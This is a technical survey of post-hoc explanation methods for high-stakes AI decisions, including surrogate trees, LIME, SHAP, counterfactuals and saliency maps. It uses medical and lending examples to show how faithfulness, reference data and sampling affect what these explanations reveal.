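# Post-hoc explanations from a second model as evidence for high-stakes AI decisions

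## What these explanations are and what they would have to prove

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a decision, produced afterward by something other than the computation that made the decision. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) have developed many ways to produce these explanations, because some of the most accurate machine-learning models reach their outputs by calculations that nobody can follow. They matter most in fields like medicine, lending and criminal justice, where a person has to act on the output and may later have to defend it.

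A hospital might use a model to estimate how likely a patient with chronic heart failure is to be back in hospital within 30 days, based on age, laboratory results, other illnesses, medication and earlier hospital stays. The model flags one patient as high risk, but its only output is a number. A second program therefore takes the same patient's data, works out how much each item contributed to the number, and shows the doctor a ranked bar chart, perhaps with earlier hospital stays at the top and a laboratory result below them. Anyone who relies on the chart needs to know what it is evidence of. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) uses an invented case much like this one to show how many choices lie behind such a chart.

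The model that flagged the patient is a black-box model, meaning that people cannot follow how it reaches its decisions. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) says a model may be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. Disclosure would solve only the second problem. The program that drew the chart is an explainer, which Rudin describes as a second model or procedure that people create to explain the first. An interpretable model, such as a short list of if-then rules, needs no explainer, at least in principle, because it is simple or constrained enough for people to follow its computation. Rudin wants high-stakes decisions to rest on models of this kind.

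A user can also ask a language model why it gave an answer. The reply, called a self-explanation, involves no second model, but the model generates it as new text, and nothing guarantees that it describes the computation behind the answer.

### Where the separate explainer came from

The idea is older than deep learning. Expert systems, the rule-based programs of the 1970s and 1980s, at first explained their conclusions by replaying their steps. MYCIN, a medical consultation program from Stanford, answered "why" and "how" queries from a trace of its reasoning. Engineers could use such a trace to find and repair faults, but Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, objected that it suited engineers far better than users. They proposed treating explanation as a problem-solving process in its own right that could substantially reorganise the line of reasoning and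 add domain knowledge to support the result.

Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, wrote that the explainer could substitute a more understandable strategy if the system's own was too complicated for a user. Wick compared this with human experts, who often cannot remember how they solved a problem and piece together an account from partial memory and textbook knowledge, and thought this freedom might be part of why human explanations are so good. But it also allows an explanation to differ from how the problem was actually solved, and a user who receives only the reconstruction cannot tell by how much.

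Neural networks had no rules to replay, so Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, treated the network as something to question. Their program, TREPAN, asks a trained network to classify every training case and then grows a decision tree, a branching series of questions, that reproduces the network's answers. Where a branch holds too few cases, TREPAN makes up more that fit the branch and asks the network about those as well, so that it considers at least 1,000 cases before it settles on a question. It always extends the branch *n* with the highest value of

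reach(*n*) × (1 − fidelity(*n*)),

which is to say the branch where many cases arrive and the tree still often disagrees with the network. In the experiments it stopped at 15 questions or earlier, to keep the tree readable.

A simple model fitted to imitate a black-box model is called a surrogate, and its fidelity is the share of cases in which the two give the same answer. Craven and Shavlik measured the fidelity of decision trees fitted to imitate neural networks on four data sets, and found values between 85.7% and 95.9%. On records of 303 heart-disease patients, fidelity was 94.1%, so the tree and the network disagreed on about one patient in seventeen. The tree classified 81.8% of the heart patients correctly, compared with 84.5% for the network and 71.0% for a tree trained directly on the data by a standard method.

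In May 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a four-year programme on explainable AI. Gunning and Aha list the agency's three strategies in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. Teams could build more interpretable models. They could experiment on a black-box model from outside and infer an approximate, explainable one, much as TREPAN had done. Or they could modify deep learning itself, for example by training a second deep network to generate explanations without explicitly identifying what the features inside the original network mean.

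The programme's user studies drew about 12,700 participants. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek's July 2021 summary of the studies, reported that people preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave decisions alone, but that explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for the help to matter.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on, should be kept separate from plausibility, how convincing the explanation seems to a reader. Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is a text generator that learns to explain a model's decisions from explanations written by people. It learns to write like those people, but nothing in that training ties its explanations to the computation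 of the model it explains.

The danger is greatest when readers mistake plausibility for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case because it has legal consequences. The judge cannot catch the error by reading more carefully, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it. So when a panel of doctors rates explanations as sensible, the ratings measure plausibility but don't test whether the explanations are faithful.

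Plausibility is especially easy to mistake for faithfulness in self-explanations. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training a language model on human feedback may make its self-explanations less faithful, and adds that most evaluations of self-explanations assess plausibility.

Fidelity is a better guide than a reader's impression, but it can also mislead. Running a surrogate and a black-box model on the same patient reveals whether their outputs disagree, but not whether they agree for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in parole and bail decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS that used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate that uses race can closely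 imitate a model that doesn't. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond those correlations. ProPublica's model may have described a real pattern in the scores, but it could not show how COMPAS computes them.

Faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies, so it will misdescribe the model somewhere, and Jacovi and Goldberg regard strict faithfulness as a "unicorn". They prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model, task or group of similar inputs. They also hold interpretable models to the same standard, because the claim that a model is inherently interpretable has to be verified too. Measurement has lagged behind the definitions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) still lists reliable evaluation of explanations among the field's difficulties, and devotes part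 of the thesis to testing whether existing measures of faithfulness can be trusted.

### Four readers and their questions

Researchers call an explanation local if it covers one decision and global if it covers the whole model. The bar chart for the heart-failure patient is local, and TREPAN's tree is global. The chart doesn't show how the model will handle the next patient's case, and the tree's output for this patient may differ from the network's. Which kind of explanation a reader needs depends on what they have to decide. Dhar and colleagues distinguish four groups: people who use a model's outputs in their work, people affected by those outputs, auditors and compliance officers who check the model, and its developers.

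The doctor with the heart-failure alert is an expert in medicine but not in machine learning, and has to decide quickly whether to intervene. A useful explanation would give the doctor some reason to think this alert is right or wrong. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for explanation methods, describes domain experts as asking whether a prediction agrees with domain knowledge. A bar chart can help answer that only if it lists what the model used, because otherwise the doctor is checking a reason that played no part in the alert.

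A patient, or an applicant whom a lender has refused, wants to know what to dispute or change. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) mentions a loan applicant who wants to lower a risk score and a defendant who suspects discrimination in a bail decision. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) sets the demanding test that such people must be able to examine the reasoning behind the decision, find the point they disagree with and challenge it there. The scores from LIME and SHAP, two widely used explainers, fail this test because a challenge to the scores is a challenge to an approximation of the model. Leonelli goes too far in denying that these explanations have any formal relationship to the model, since both methods calculate their scores from the model's outputs. Even so, an applicant who refutes the listed reason has not yet shown that the lender's model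 would have decided differently.

Regulators and auditors ask about the model as a whole, including whether it is safe and whether it treats groups of people fairly. Turek says they need decision patterns that are defensible and meet policy. Charts explaining individual patients' predictions do not supply this by themselves, even if there are a thousand of them. Dhar and colleagues point out that in the heart-failure example, earlier hospital stays and access to medication may correlate with a patient's social and economic position. The chart would then present these factors as plain medical facts, so even a perfectly faithful chart could fail to help an auditor judge fairness.

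Developers are looking for faults and can tolerate raw numbers and slow computations to find them. An explanation's plausibility is of little use to them and may do harm, because if a model has learned to rely on something absurd, a faithful explanation of it should look absurd.

These needs can conflict. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may worry about applicants gaming a model they understand well. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) contrasts clinicians, who typically want to inspect what each feature contributed, with patients, who need accessible wording that does not alarm them. It also cites studies in which explanations poorly suited to their readers led to inappropriate reliance, even though the underlying evidence was technically correct. Readers within a single group also differ. A senior cardiologist and an overworked junior doctor, for example, will not read the same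 bar chart with the same care.

Jacovi and Goldberg give an extreme example of an explanation that is useful to one reader but not to others. Their fictional explainer marks up a text that a model has classified, highlighting random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users find highlighted words more convincing than highlighted punctuation, so they follow the model more often when it is right and do better at their task. Sun uses the term "utility" for this quality of helping a user reach a goal. But none of the highlights reflects how the model classified the text, so they would mislead an auditor, a developer or an applicant who took them for the model's reasons.

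### A faithful explanation of a wrong decision

If the doctor's chart is faithful, it shows which data moved the estimate for this patient. The estimate may still be badly wrong, because a good explainer accounts for wrong outputs as accurately as right ones. Jacovi and Goldberg say that a test of faithfulness should not depend on whether the model's answer was correct. The doctor needs other evidence to believe the alert, chiefly how often the model's predictions have matched what later happened to patients.

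Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, lay out the gap as a chain. Call the real process in the world *f*, the model *h* and the explanation *g*. The model approximates the process, and the explanation approximates the model:

*f* ← *h* ← *g*

Comparing *g* with *h* tests faithfulness, and comparing the predictions of *h* with the outcomes of *f* tests reliability. Oh and Jin argue that a model and its explanation could pass both tests perfectly and still not show that *h* works the way *f* works, because neither test examines how *f* works. For example, earlier hospital stays might predict readmission very well as a proxy for something missing from the model's inputs, such as how a patient manages at home. Passing both tests would not justify a doctor in concluding from the chart that the earlier stays caused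 the present risk.

Oh and Jin, writing about scientific discovery, concede that reliability alone can justify believing a prediction. By the same reasoning, a hospital doctor who only needs to know which patients to watch can rely on the model's track record, with or without an explanatory chart. But deciding what to treat requires evidence about causes, which even a perfectly faithful chart does not contain.

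## Simple stand-in models and feature scores

Explainers for tabular data, such as patient records and loan files, mostly produce either a small model that imitates the black-box model or a list of scores that divides one output among the inputs. They do this by running many cases through the black-box model and summarising the outputs. The summary depends on which cases the explainer runs and how heavily it weights each one, but the doctor or loan applicant who reads the result rarely sees those settings.

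### One tree for the whole model

Suppose an analyst wants a decision tree that can stand in for the heart-failure model on every patient. As TREPAN did, a tree-learning program fits a small tree to the model's own predictions, here for a few thousand patient records, and ignores who really came back to hospital. With *f* for the black-box model and *g* for the tree, the aim is to make

(1/*n*) Σ 1[*g*(*xᵢ*) ≠ *f*(*xᵢ*)] + λ × size(*g*)

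as small as possible. The first term is the share of the *n* records on which tree and model disagree. The second is a charge for complexity, where size(*g*) counts the tree's end points. With λ = 0.01, an extra end point has to remove at least one percentage point of disagreement to be worth adding. Rudin uses this objective to train interpretable models on real outcomes, and it becomes an objective for surrogates once the black-box model's predictions replace the outcomes. Most tree-learning programs only approximate the best tree, because they pick one question at a time.

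The analyst then measures fidelity on fresh records, but a high figure can be misleading. If a lender's model refuses 7% of applicants, a tree with no splits that approves everybody will match the model 93% of the time while getting every refusal wrong. An analyst explaining refusals should therefore also report fidelity among the refused applicants. For a model that outputs a probability, a common measure is the average squared difference between its output and the stand-in's.

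In her best-known argument against surrogates, Rudin considers one with 90% fidelity, meaning that it agrees with the black-box model 90% of the time. Its explanations are wrong the other 10% of the time, so she argues that nobody can trust them, and therefore nobody can trust the black-box model either.

The argument works best when readers cannot tell whether they are looking at one of the tenth of cases where the tree and the model disagree. A hospital with both models can run them on each patient and withhold the tree's explanation whenever their outputs differ. Some patients would then get no explanation, quite possibly the unusual ones for whom the doctor most wanted it, but nobody would see an explanation for an output the model did not give. The last step, from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the model, is weaker still, because the hospital can judge the model by its track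 record.

Rudin's objection to ProPublica's model of COMPAS is harder to answer, because it applies even at 100% fidelity. For example, a model might predict rearrest for anyone with at least three earlier offences. If everyone from one district in the records has at least three and nobody else does, a tree that uses only district will match the model on every record. More records of the same kind won't expose the mistake, so the analyst has to test the model on an invented person from that district with no earlier offences.

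COMPAS is secret, so outsiders could not run that test on it, and ProPublica had only the scores of real defendants. Rudin adds that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and a linear surrogate can give race a weight just because it cannot fit a nonlinear effect of age.

Rudin would rather call such surrogates "summaries of predictions", which fits what a tree can do. An auditor can use an accurate summary to learn a good deal about which kinds of applicant a lender turns away, however the model computes its predictions. But a summary isn't enough for an applicant who wants to know which factors counted against them in the model's calculation.

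### LIME: a simple model around one case

The example of the invented person from the district suggests a better method, which is to change the inputs deliberately and watch the output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, used this idea to build an explainer called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME fits a surrogate only near the case in question, rather than trying to imitate the whole model. It works in five steps.

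1. Describe the case as a row of ones, with a one for each item a person can understand, such as a symptom in a record, a word in a text or a patch of an image.
2. Make thousands of variants by switching random sets of ones to zero.
3. Turn each variant *z′* back into a proper input *z*, run it through the black-box model and record the output *f*(*z*).
4. Give each variant a weight for its closeness to the original case *x*, using π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²), where *D* is a distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
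5. Choose at most *K* items with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then fit the coefficients of those items by weighted least squares.

The fitted surrogate is *g*(*z′*) = *w* · *z′*, and the fit minimises

Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z′*))².

The coefficients *w* are the explanation. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu, and sneezing and headache get positive coefficients while the absence of fatigue gets a negative one.

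The width σ strongly affects the explanation. A variant at distance σ from the case has a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance has a weight of 0.02. Suppose an alarm fires only if a patient has both low blood pressure and raised lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. For a patient with both, keeping or removing each factor gives four variants, and the alarm fires only for the one that keeps both. If σ is so large that all four count equally, a linear fit with a constant term gives each factor a coefficient of 0.5 and outputs 0.75 for this patient, although the true output is 1. If σ is so small that the variant with neither factor hardly counts, each coefficient approaches 1.

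Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models whose workings they already knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews, and restricted these models to at most ten words for any one review. On average, LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of the words the model had used. This tested faithfulness directly, because the explanations could be compared with a known answer. But models that simple don't need an explainer, and success on them doesn't guarantee success on a deep network. The test also measured only whether LIME found the right words, not whether it ranked them correctly by importance.

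The method's inventors acknowledge that it has limits. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no selection of image patches will show why. If the model's output changes sharply and irregularly even among inputs close to the case being explained, no linear surrogate will be faithful there.

### SHAP: dividing up one output

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that LIME's weights and other settings were chosen by rule of thumb. They started instead from three properties that good scores should have. Local accuracy requires that the scores, added to a base value, equal the model's output for the case. The wide LIME fit to the alarm does not meet this requirement. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that an input's contribution grows or stays the same, that input's score must not fall. Missingness requires that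 an input absent from the case get a score of zero. They showed that only one set of additive scores has all three properties, and named their method SHAP (Shapley additive explanations).

The scores are Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to share out the proceeds of a cooperative game. Here the inputs are the players and the model's output is what they share. Imagine revealing a patient's *d* inputs one at a time and noting how much the output moves at each step. The amount depends on the order, so the method averages over all possible orders. The score of input *i* is

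φ*ᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The value function *v*(*S*) stands for the model's output when only the inputs in *S* are known.

An exact calculation needs *v* for every possible set of inputs, which means 1,024 sets for ten inputs, 65,536 for sixteen and more than a billion for thirty. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP saves work by turning the problem into a LIME-style regression with different weights. With *M* inputs, a variant that keeps *s* of them gets the weight

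(*M* − 1) / [C(*M*, *s*) × *s* × (*M* − *s*)],

where C(*M*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* inputs from *M*. For four inputs the weights are 0.25, 0.125 and 0.25 for variants that keep one, two and three of them. So a variant that keeps almost nothing counts as much as one that keeps almost everything, whereas LIME's weights only fall with distance. Variants that keep all the inputs or none get infinite weight, which forces the scores to add up exactly. When there are too many sets to try, Kernel SHAP uses a sample of them.

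### Compared with whom?

Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so *v*(*S*) needs some values to fill the gaps. The usual solution is to borrow them from other people. The program keeps the patient's own values for the inputs in *S*, takes the rest from a reference patient *Z*, and averages over a set of reference patients called the background data:

*v*(*S*) = average over *Z* of *f*(*x_S*, *Z*_rest).

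The lactate alarm shows how much this choice matters. With two inputs, the Shapley formula is just the average of two differences. The score for lactate is

½ [*v*(lactate) − *v*(nothing)] + ½ [*v*(both) − *v*(pressure)].

Suppose first that the reference patient has normal lactate and normal blood pressure. Revealing lactate first doesn't set off the alarm, because the blood pressure value still comes from the reference patient. Revealing lactate after blood pressure does set it off. Lactate therefore adds 0 in one order and 1 in the other, so its score is the average, 0.5. Blood pressure also scores 0.5, by the same reasoning.

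Suppose the reference patient has low pressure but normal lactate. Revealing lactate sets off the alarm in either order, so lactate scores 1. Revealing pressure never changes anything, because the borrowed value was already low, so pressure scores 0. If the reference patient has raised lactate but normal pressure, the scores reverse. If the reference patient has both problems, the alarm is already on, so both factors score 0.

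| Reference patient | Base value | Lactate score | Pressure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Low pressure only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Raised lactate only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both problems | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average, all four equally likely | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The model and the patient are the same in every row. Each row adds up to 1, the alarm's true output, so a doctor cannot choose between the rows by checking their totals.

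Real background data can skew the scores just as much. Suppose a hospital takes its reference patients from a ward where 90% have low blood pressure and 10% have raised lactate, independently of each other. The base value is then 0.09, lactate scores 0.855 and pressure scores 0.055. If the reference patients came from a ward with the opposite pattern, pressure would be at the top of the chart for the same patient.

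For this reason, Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, treat the scores as contrasts that explain why the output for one case differs from the outputs for a chosen group of reference cases. On that reading, none of the rows is wrong, but a chart that doesn't name its reference group is incomplete. A refused applicant might get one leading reason when compared with all applicants and another when compared with approved ones. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) cites advice from Google to use a single reference case only when there is an informative one. A patient with normal readings is an obvious candidate for the alarm, but it is much less obvious what a normal loan applicant would be.

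### Scores for inputs the model never used

Borrowing values from other people can create impossible cases, such as a ten-year-old with a pensioner's medical history, and a model's output for them may mean very little. The alternative is to average only over realistic cases, by filling the gaps with values that tend to occur alongside the known ones. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP this way, as a conditional expectation, and use borrowing as an approximation that assumes the inputs are independent.

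When inputs are correlated, the two versions can give very different scores. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compared them on a linear model that predicts the progression of diabetes. The data covered ten measurements from 442 patients, but the model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood test. The conditional version gave nonzero scores to the other seven measurements as well. The version that switches each input to a reference case's value gave those seven a score of zero, as it always does for inputs the model ignores. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) has a similar example, in which an unused input scores as high as the correlated input the model uses.

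As in the COMPAS case, a conditional score for race could be large even if the model never used race, and Sundararajan and Najmi warn that this could mislead someone checking whether a model is fair. The score is still informative, because knowing a person's race may help an outsider guess the model's output. But it reflects the data as well as the model, so someone accusing the model of using race needs a score calculated by changing race and holding everything else fixed.

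The conditional version also works poorly with precise measurements. If no other patient in the records shares any of this patient's exact values, then revealing any one value identifies the patient. The first input revealed gets all the credit, so after averaging over the orders, every input has the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi report that a tiny amount of noise in the diabetes data made all ten scores identical. Grouping similar patients avoids this, but the scores then depend on how similar the patients have to be. The proof that Shapley values are unique holds only after someone has chosen *v*, and Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the many possible choices make the uniqueness result "meaningless".

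### Different answers on different runs

The scores can change from one run to the next even after an analyst has chosen a version and a reference population. To save time, programs usually draw a small random sample of reference cases, and a new sample gives slightly different scores.

Small changes in the reference sample can change a ranking. Suppose the program draws 100 reference patients from a population where the four kinds in the table are equally common. Lactate and pressure should get the same score, but lactate will score higher whenever the sample contains more patients with only low pressure than with only raised lactate. The gap will typically be around 0.07. Only about 6% of samples produce an exact tie, so nearly every chart will show a leading factor, and two charts from separate samples will show different leading factors about 45% of the time.

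Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on real data in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. They kept the trained model and the case fixed, drew 100 reference cases, computed the scores, and repeated the process five times. On a data set of 45,000 borrowers, with a neural network that predicted serious late payment, the top-ranked input differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. Kernel SHAP could try all 1,024 sets of the ten inputs, so the changing reference sample is the likely cause.

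Results were steadier on two small data sets, one about German borrowers and one about diabetes. The input that usually ranked first did so in about 96% to 97% of runs, compared with 70.2% for the 45,000 borrowers. But lower rankings could still change. For one refused German applicant, one run listed the loan amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three inputs, and another listed savings, checking account status and credit history.

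A common measure of stability, the straight-line distance between two sets of scores, did not detect these changes in rank, even though ranks are what people read. The distance almost never exceeded the level that Hwang and colleagues used as a benchmark for random variation, because the scores had barely changed. A confident prediction did not guarantee a stable explanation either. When a model assigns a very high probability that a borrower will repay, all the scores may be small and close together, so a slight change can reorder them.

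The online lender Upstart uses such rankings to choose the reasons it gives for refusing an application. Its *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices* describes adding up the SHAP values of similar inputs and ranking the groups by how much they hurt the application. Grouping could make the ranking more stable if the inputs that swap places are in the same group, but it would not help the German applicant if savings and loan duration are in different groups.

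More careful sampling helps somewhat. Picking 100 cases to resemble the full data set cut disagreement over the top input from 42.9% to 32.0%. Replacing the sample with 100 cluster centres, each representing a group of similar cases, made the runs agree much more closely, but often on a different answer from the one based on the full training data. With a decision tree as the model, the top three inputs from cluster centres differed from the full-data result by more than the yardstick in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random samples. The centres in effect form a different reference population, so a lender who uses them gets repeatable explanations, but relative to that population rather than the full training data.

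Using all the training data as reference cases removes the sampling noise but takes more computing time. Explaining 9,000 borrowers with just 100 reference cases and 1,024 sets took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on one graphics processor. Retraining the model also changes the explanations, and on the smaller data sets it generally changed them more than redrawing the reference cases did. A hospital that updates its model every few months could therefore find a different factor at the top of a patient's chart even though the predictions are about as accurate as before.

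### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation needs neither a reference group nor a ranking. It states a change to the input that would have changed the decision. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, write the standard version as a search for the smallest change *v* that moves the case into another class:

minimise ‖*v*‖ subject to class(*x* + *v*) ≠ class(*x*).

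In practice, programs look for *v* with search methods that may miss the smallest change. Running the model once more on the altered case shows whether the change they found flips the decision. For the lactate alarm, there are two equally short answers: the alarm would have stayed silent with normal lactate, and also with normal blood pressure. Both are exactly true of the model, unlike a single pair of scores given without a reference patient.

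To find the "smallest" change, a program needs a rule for how many dollars of debt equal one year of employment, and an applicant may weigh the two differently. Rudin gives the example of a lender that could tell someone to cut their debt by $5,000 and raise their savings by half, or to find a job that pays $500 more a week. Only the applicant can judge which is easier, and they may have to try before they know. A counterfactual also describes a change that would be enough to alter the decision, so an applicant would be wrong to read it as the lender's only objection.

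### Stating the error

Defenders of these tools can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that an approximation is useful if its error is reported. Engineers and doctors rely on approximate measurements every day. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed showing users how closely LIME's surrogate matches the original model on variants of their case. Merrick and Taly put confidence intervals on Shapley values, and Hwang and colleagues propose running explainers several times and reporting the spread of the rankings.

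These improvements would stop a lender from presenting a near-tie as a clear leading reason, but each figure covers only one kind of error. A confidence interval shows how far the scores might move with another sample from the same reference population, but not whether that population was the right one. LIME's fit shows how closely the stand-in model's outputs match the original model's. None of these figures measures how much the scores reveal about the original model's behaviour on other cases, which Günther and colleagues examine with formal proofs.

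The case for rough explanations is strongest when the aim is to find a major fault. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs. They deliberately chose wolves on snow and huskies without it, so the classifier learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations of the same predictions, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the change may come from the second look. Still, a rough explanation was enough here because the students only had to notice that the highlighted patches were background. Ranking four closely matched reasons for refusing a loan requires far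 more precision.

The largest test of such tools in lending comes from FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, and researchers at Stanford's business school. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) gave the same credit models to seven companies that sell diagnostic tools. They also ran open-source tools themselves, including SHAP, according to a workshop paper from the project with the same title. The models ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. The data came from a credit bureau's representative sample of US consumers between 2009 and 2017.

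The researchers judged the tools on three jobs that US lenders have to do: telling refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal, checking whether a model disadvantages protected groups, and testing how a model performs when economic conditions change. For each job, they asked whether a tool reliably identified inputs related to the model's predictions. They call this fidelity, although it is closer to what other researchers call faithfulness. They also asked whether the information helped someone do the job and, as FinRegLab describes it, whether different tools gave consistent answers to the same question about the same model. Such agreement is reassuring but not conclusive, because tools that use the same reference group or method can make the same errors.

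For all three jobs, Blattner and colleagues found tools that identified relevant information about the models. This is evidence against dismissing all post-hoc explanations as worthless to lenders. However, no tool or approach did best on every job, and the researchers stress that results depend on how lenders and vendors set up and monitor the tools. A lender that tells a regulator only that it "uses SHAP" therefore leaves out much of what the regulator would need to know, including the reference population, the sample size and whether the top reasons stay the same on a second run.

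## Heat maps over medical images

A ranked list of reasons works for a loan file because every input has a name. A chest X-ray shrunk to 320 by 320 pixels is 102,400 unnamed brightness values, and a radiologist could not use a ranked list of them. Explainers for images instead colour each part of the picture according to its score, producing a heat map, also called a saliency map. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, an overview of the field, describes one such method, Grad-CAM, as widely used to locate lesions on chest X-rays.

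### From gradients to Grad-CAM

The simplest heat map shows the input gradient. If *S*(*x*) is a network's score for pneumonia on the image *x*, the value for pixel *i* is

∂*S*/∂*xᵢ*,

which is how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, gives the values for all the pixels in one pass. For a linear model, *S* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the gradient is just the pair of weights. For a deep network, it describes only tiny changes to this one image. If the network is already so sure of pneumonia that a slightly fainter shadow would barely change its score, the gradient over the shadow is close to zero, even if the score would collapse without the shadow.

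Integrated gradients, a method designed to fix this, adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline image *x̄*, typically all black, to the real one:

(*xᵢ* − *x̄ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*x̄* + α(*x* − *x̄*))/∂*xᵢ* dα.

The choice of baseline matters here, much as the choice of reference patient does for SHAP. A pixel that is black in both the baseline and the image being explained gets a score of zero, however the network uses it. This is a problem for collapsed lungs, which appear as dark regions on an X-ray. Two other variants are designed to produce cleaner maps. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation discards negative values on the way back through the network, so it no longer computes the true gradient.

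*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) moved the calculation from the pixels to a late layer of the network. The method is for convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across an image. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each recording where one learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM has five steps.

1. Run the image through the network and take the score *y* for the class of interest, such as pneumonia.
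2. Use backpropagation to find how much *y* would change with each cell of each feature map *Aₖ*.
3. Average these gradients over the *Z* cells of each feature map, which gives the map a single weight: α*ₖ* = (1/*Z*) Σ*ᵢⱼ* ∂*y*/∂*Aₖ*(*i*, *j*).
4. Add the feature maps together using these weights, and set negative totals to zero: *L*(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σ*ₖ* α*ₖAₖ*(*i*, *j*)).
5. Stretch the grid *L* to the size of the image and colour it.

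Suppose two feature maps have weights 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where their values are 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 and shows up as hot. A cell where their values are 1 and 5 gets −0.5, which step 4 turns into zero, so the doctor does not see that this region counted against pneumonia. Step 3 also loses information. If a pattern raises the score in one lung and lowers it equally in the other, its average weight is zero and it disappears from the map, even though the network uses it. The grid is also coarse. Two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used had a 14 by 14 grid, so each cell would be 2.5 cm wide on an X-ray 35 cm wide.

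These methods run on the first network and do not train a second model. Selvaraju and colleagues stress that Grad-CAM needs no retraining and no change to the network's design. In one respect the methods improve on LIME, because they use the network's own internal values instead of fitting a second model to its outputs. But the doctor still receives a short summary of a very long computation and has to decide what it is evidence of. A hot patch over the lower left lung might look the same whether the network detected pneumonia there or responded to a tube or the edge of a rib.

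### Scrambling the network

Selvaraju and colleagues found that guided backpropagation, one of the older methods, produced nearly identical maps for "dog" and "cat" on a photograph of both animals, whereas Grad-CAM highlighted whichever animal they asked about. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a more general check, which replaces the network's weights with random numbers. The weights contain everything the network has learned, so a map that reflects what it learned should change.

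"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised the weights of the image classifier Inception v3 in 17 stages, from the output layer down to the input, and compared the maps at each stage with the originals. It repeated the test on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The input gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. The maps from guided backpropagation, and from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM, stayed the same even after all the learned weights had been randomised.

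Randomizing the top layers scrambled the positive and negative scores from integrated gradients almost immediately, but the bird in the photograph was still visible in the map. The method multiplies the gradient by the image, so even a random gradient produces a map that looks like the bird.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise the shuffled labels with more than 95% accuracy. Such a network has learned nothing that helps it classify new images, but guided backpropagation highlighted most of the digit in a picture of a zero. The researchers also compared several kinds of map with the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model, and found them strikingly similar. A map of this kind over a chest X-ray could look sensible simply because ribs, heart and lungs have edges.

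A method that fails the test is plainly unsuitable for explaining what the network learned. Passing shows much less, because a map can change with the weights and still be wrong. Even the failures depend on the experiment. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. A network trained on digits should produce a different map from one trained on shapes, and both should differ from a random network's. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, as did the plain gradient.

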